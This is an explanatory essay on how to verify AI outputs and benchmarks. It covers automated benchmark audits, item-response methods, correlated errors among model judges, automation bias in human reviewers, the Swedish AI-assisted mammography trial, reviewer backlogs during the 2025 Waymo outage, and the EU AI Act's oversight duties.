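*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a model as a checker on a large scale. The system, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses one agent to download a benchmark's files and put them into a common format. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, reads each task's instructions, its answer key or tests, and the software environment it runs in. It reports any problems with evidence and a suggested fix. A problem counts as major if it makes the task unsolvable and minor if someone with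 enough expertise could work around it.

The researchers ran the system on 168 benchmarks with 34,285 tasks. It reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The share with major problems ranged from 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, to 42.2% in safety benchmarks, which often need complicated grading.

A model found all of these problems, so its findings need to be checked. The strongest test uses Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. Its maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing the audit, and the researchers counted 21 separate problems that those fixes addressed. The table gives the audit's recall (the share of known problems it found) and precision (the share of its findings that were right). The higher figure in each pair includes partial matches.

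| Findings compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 problems fixed by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |
| 24 known problems in BixBench (biology) | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| 12 known problems in ScienceAgentBench | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |
| Expert review of 56 major findings | – | 73% / 91% |

Precision is highest in the last row, where experts judged each finding on its merits. In the other rows, a finding counts as wrong if it isn't on a list, which may be incomplete. Suppose an audit of a benchmark reports 25 problems: 15 that the maintainers have fixed, 6 real ones that nobody has fixed, and 4 that aren't real. Its precision measured against the fixes is 60% (15 of 25), but its true precision is 84% (21 of 25). When Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had left alone, they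 judged 8 to be fully right, although they were grading their own tool.

An incomplete list can distort recall too, but in either direction. The audit in the example found 75% of the listed problems and 70% of all problems. If the problems nobody has noticed are the hardest to notice, true recall could be much lower than measured recall.

A single audit misses a lot. On eight benchmarks, the researchers also gave the auditor recordings of AI agents attempting the tasks. On average, it had flagged only 53% of the major problems it found this way as major when it read the files alone. As with confident learning, someone also has to check the flags before deleting any tasks.

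Still, the audit found faults that people had missed. Experts wrote many of these tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is part of the problem, because experts unknowingly leave out requirements they take for granted.

### Item-response audits

People can also find bad questions without reading them, using only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A model that does well overall should be more likely than a weak one to get any given question right. If strong models mostly fail a question that weak ones mostly pass, the recorded answer is probably wrong.

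In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) scored each question in nine benchmarks by how its results correlate with results on other questions in the same benchmark. People with relevant expertise then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, an expert used the scores to find 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. The method works better with more models and more varied ones, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

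Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a curve to each question, using a method from human exams:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model succeeds with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each question's curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the recorded answer, and the question is suspect.

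One study used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks to find questions whose labels might be wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the recorded answer did almost as well, at 91.5%. But if strong models make the same mistake, they will disagree with a correct label, the method will flag it, and GPT-5.4 will probably confirm the flag. Truong and colleagues' 84% is lower, but it is better evidence because people made the final judgement.

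Truong and colleagues also tried using a model for the first review. They gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with the recorded answers and some models' responses, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. However, 93.3% of the faults were in the automatic grading, which, for example, accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Such faults are easy to confirm once someone looks. A Thai exam needed a native speaker to review it, and that reviewer found questions that depended on cultural norms and had no single right answer. According to the researchers, people who aren't native speakers often can't see such problems, even with translation tools.

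### Agreement among people and models

Models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, alpha between people averaged 0.61. Excluding the oldest model, alpha between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, alpha was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those same models and people. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), two people chose the same label 79.2% of the time, and the best model matched the agreed human label 79.9% of the time.

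Models also tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), six models and 34 crowd workers labeled social media posts about the 2024 US election. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. The last column compares the majority vote of three models with that of three people.

| Label | Two models | Two people | Model majority and human majority |
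|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The models seem to share an interpretation of "speculation" that differs from the crowd workers'. The table doesn't show which interpretation is better, because a majority vote among three people who rarely agree is a poor standard. Models sometimes disagree with each other too. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled medical answers under identical instructions, and one accepted nearly every answer on two criteria where the others were stricter.

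High agreement can also hide a loss of detail. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used a model as one of two annotators on a five-level scale, then replaced it with a person. The model used only three of the five levels over fifty judgements, but on a yes-or-no version of the task, its agreement with the human annotator was higher than the agreement between two people.

### Why agreement is not correctness

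Agreement between models misses the mistakes they share, as it did in the estimates of accuracy without labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct. A panel of k models is worth

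k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, this is 2.18 votes. However many similar models join the panel, it can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. A third of the pairs were those people disagreed on most, so some of the answers counted as errors were on pairs whose correct label is disputed.

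Models also tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not always select it. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more correlated.

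For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one accepts 10% and the other 5%, independent checkers both accept 0.5% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured between models' written answers, the figure is 2.1%. It can reach 5% if the better checker's mistakes are all shared.

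The formula also shows why a less accurate checker can be more useful. Suppose a model accepts 5% of false claims. Adding a second model that also accepts 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, leaves 2.6% of false claims undetected. Adding instead a person who accepts 20%, but whose errors are independent of the model's, leaves only 1%. This is the best statistical argument for human checking, but it depends on that independence, which can't be assumed because a misleading photograph, for example, can fool both.

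Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only modestly more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues read the answers from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations, this rate rose slightly.

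Some errors that models share can be detected without labels. For example, if two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they must share a mistake, because the claims contradict each other. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are wrong but consistent, and nothing in those answers distinguishes them from two models that are right.

### Weaknesses of human checkers

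People disagree, as the low kappas for election posts show, and their backgrounds can affect their labels. In the election study, annotators further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation. These associations were small, and because only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans, a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

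Some people also stop paying attention. In that study, some crowd workers marked every label true or every label false before the researchers tightened their entry requirements. Careful professionals face a harder version of the same problem. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads images from 300 women a week will see about two cases. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe the cognitive and emotional overload of content moderators and the difficulty of getting thousands of them to decide alike. Two of them run a company that makes moderation models, so they have an interest in how human reviewers compare with models.

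People who see a model's answer first may simply accept it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. In the formula above, deference raises ρ, so the person may add very little to the model. Checkers stay more independent if they record their own answer before seeing the model's.

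A reviewer can also make results worse by changing a model's correct answers. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases and a person on 80. The person reviews the model's answers and changes 15 of them, correcting 5 mistakes and spoiling 10 right answers. The team is right on 85 cases, which is better than the person alone but worse than the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better alone and to worsen them when the AI was.

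### The Swedish mammography trial

A well-designed combination of people and models can still do better than people alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 52,872 women had the usual reading by two radiologists. For another 53,043, an AI system sent each examination to one or two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that only high-risk examinations went to two, and that the radiologists could use the AI's findings when reading.

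The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the rates of cancers diagnosed between screenings from HealthDay (2026), and the other figures from the medical reference service epocrates. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, with those diagnosed between screenings counted as misses. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

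| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found more cancers without significantly increasing false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44.2%. This is strong evidence because the women were randomly assigned to the two kinds of reading.

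The cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most here, because they measure what screening missed without relying on the judgement of either the radiologists or the AI. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility, because most of the extra cancers in an earlier analysis were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the question, because every extra cancer found counts towards it. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if cancers between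 screenings had been just as common in both groups.

At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test whether the AI could have worked alone. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this. According to the same review of ten years of research, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 93% to 104%). But as I understand the design described in the third-reader study, examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus conference, so people still helped decide which women to recall.

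### Jobs left to people

None of this evidence shows that a person must check every answer. People are still responsible for some decisions, for reasons that do not depend on the models' accuracy.

People have to decide what a label means. Whether "speculation" covers a pundit's forecast depends on what the label is for, so data about posts can't settle the question. Chakrabarti and colleagues built a model, CoPE, that applies a written content policy to a post, which they describe as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. Large platforms already give their frontline reviewers detailed rules that leave little room for discretion, and a model can take over the work of applying them. Someone still has to write the rules and change them when they produce bad results. A model can be used to suggest definitions or find contradictions, but the people who run the platform have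 to decide which definitions to adopt.

Disputed cases need someone with the authority to settle them. If two doctors read a guideline differently, a model may offer a well-argued third opinion, but the hospital has to decide which reading to follow. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) adds that a model's more consistent labels can hide real ambiguity that disagreement between people would reveal.

Checking also needs evidence that did not come from the model. For a chest X-ray, this might be a laboratory test or the patient's later illness; for a wildlife photograph, a visit to the site. An instrument may produce this evidence, but people usually have to arrange for it. A second model looking at the same picture doesn't provide it, and neither does a tired radiologist who has already seen the first model's answer.

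### Answers that a machine can verify

Formal proofs are the clearest exception to the need for human checking. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written for it. If it accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the steps, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem about all whole numbers above 10, but accidentally writes a formal version that also requires the number to be below 5. No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion follows, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that applies to no number. Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading a long proof, so mechanical checking still saves a lot of work.

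Tests for code work in a similar way but cover less, because they check only the cases their authors thought of. In the faulty coding benchmarks discussed earlier, the tests often don't match the instructions.

### A working arrangement

A hospital that uses a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 X-rays a day could divide the checking like this:

1. Software rejects files that are damaged, have inverted colours or come from a scanner that nobody has approved.
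2. A drift alarm compares each day's scores and features with those from a reference period. An alarm may only mean that pneumonia has become more common, so the hospital responds by labelling more images.
3. The classifier passes its least confident cases, and any that look unfamiliar, to a radiologist. Suppose this is normally 50 a day.
4. A radiologist also reads 20 images a day chosen at random from all 1,000, without seeing the classifier's answers.
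5. When the radiologist and the classifier disagree, a second radiologist or a later test decides. If the label's definition was unclear, the hospital rewrites it and relabels the old cases it affects.

Without the random sample, which is the easiest part to cut, the hospital could miss a rise in confident mistakes. If the classifier's error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the radiologist would find about six errors a day in the sample, up from two. The hospital should also keep some of the relabelled cases out of training and use them to test the next version.

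### Reviewer capacity

A single change can make thousands of inputs doubtful at once. Suppose the hospital's radiologists can review 100 of these images a day, which is enough for the 50 doubtful images and 20 random ones. Then the hospital installs a new scanner, and the classifier marks 300 images a day as doubtful. With the 20 random images, the radiologists now have 320 to review, so the backlog grows by 220 a day. After five days, 1,100 images are waiting, which is 11 days' work.

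Waymo's robotaxis ran into this limit on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Their software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo then paused the service.

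The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported much worse disruption in its account of a city hearing the following March. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could handle.

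The cars had evidently detected an unusual situation and requested help, as a good detector should allow. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the result an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who handles each car separately may not know which one must move first.

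Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, people make one decision about the outage and the whole fleet applies it. This saves a lot of review, but if the decision is wrong, every car makes the same mistake. The hospital could similarly send every image from the new scanner back to ordinary reading until it has tested the classifier on that scanner's images. It shouldn't lower the confidence threshold to clear the queue, because the classifier would then decide more cases alone just when it is least reliable.

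An update for outages doesn't help with other surprises. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these practices for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act sets no ratio of reviewers to decisions. Its original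 text applied these duties from August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.
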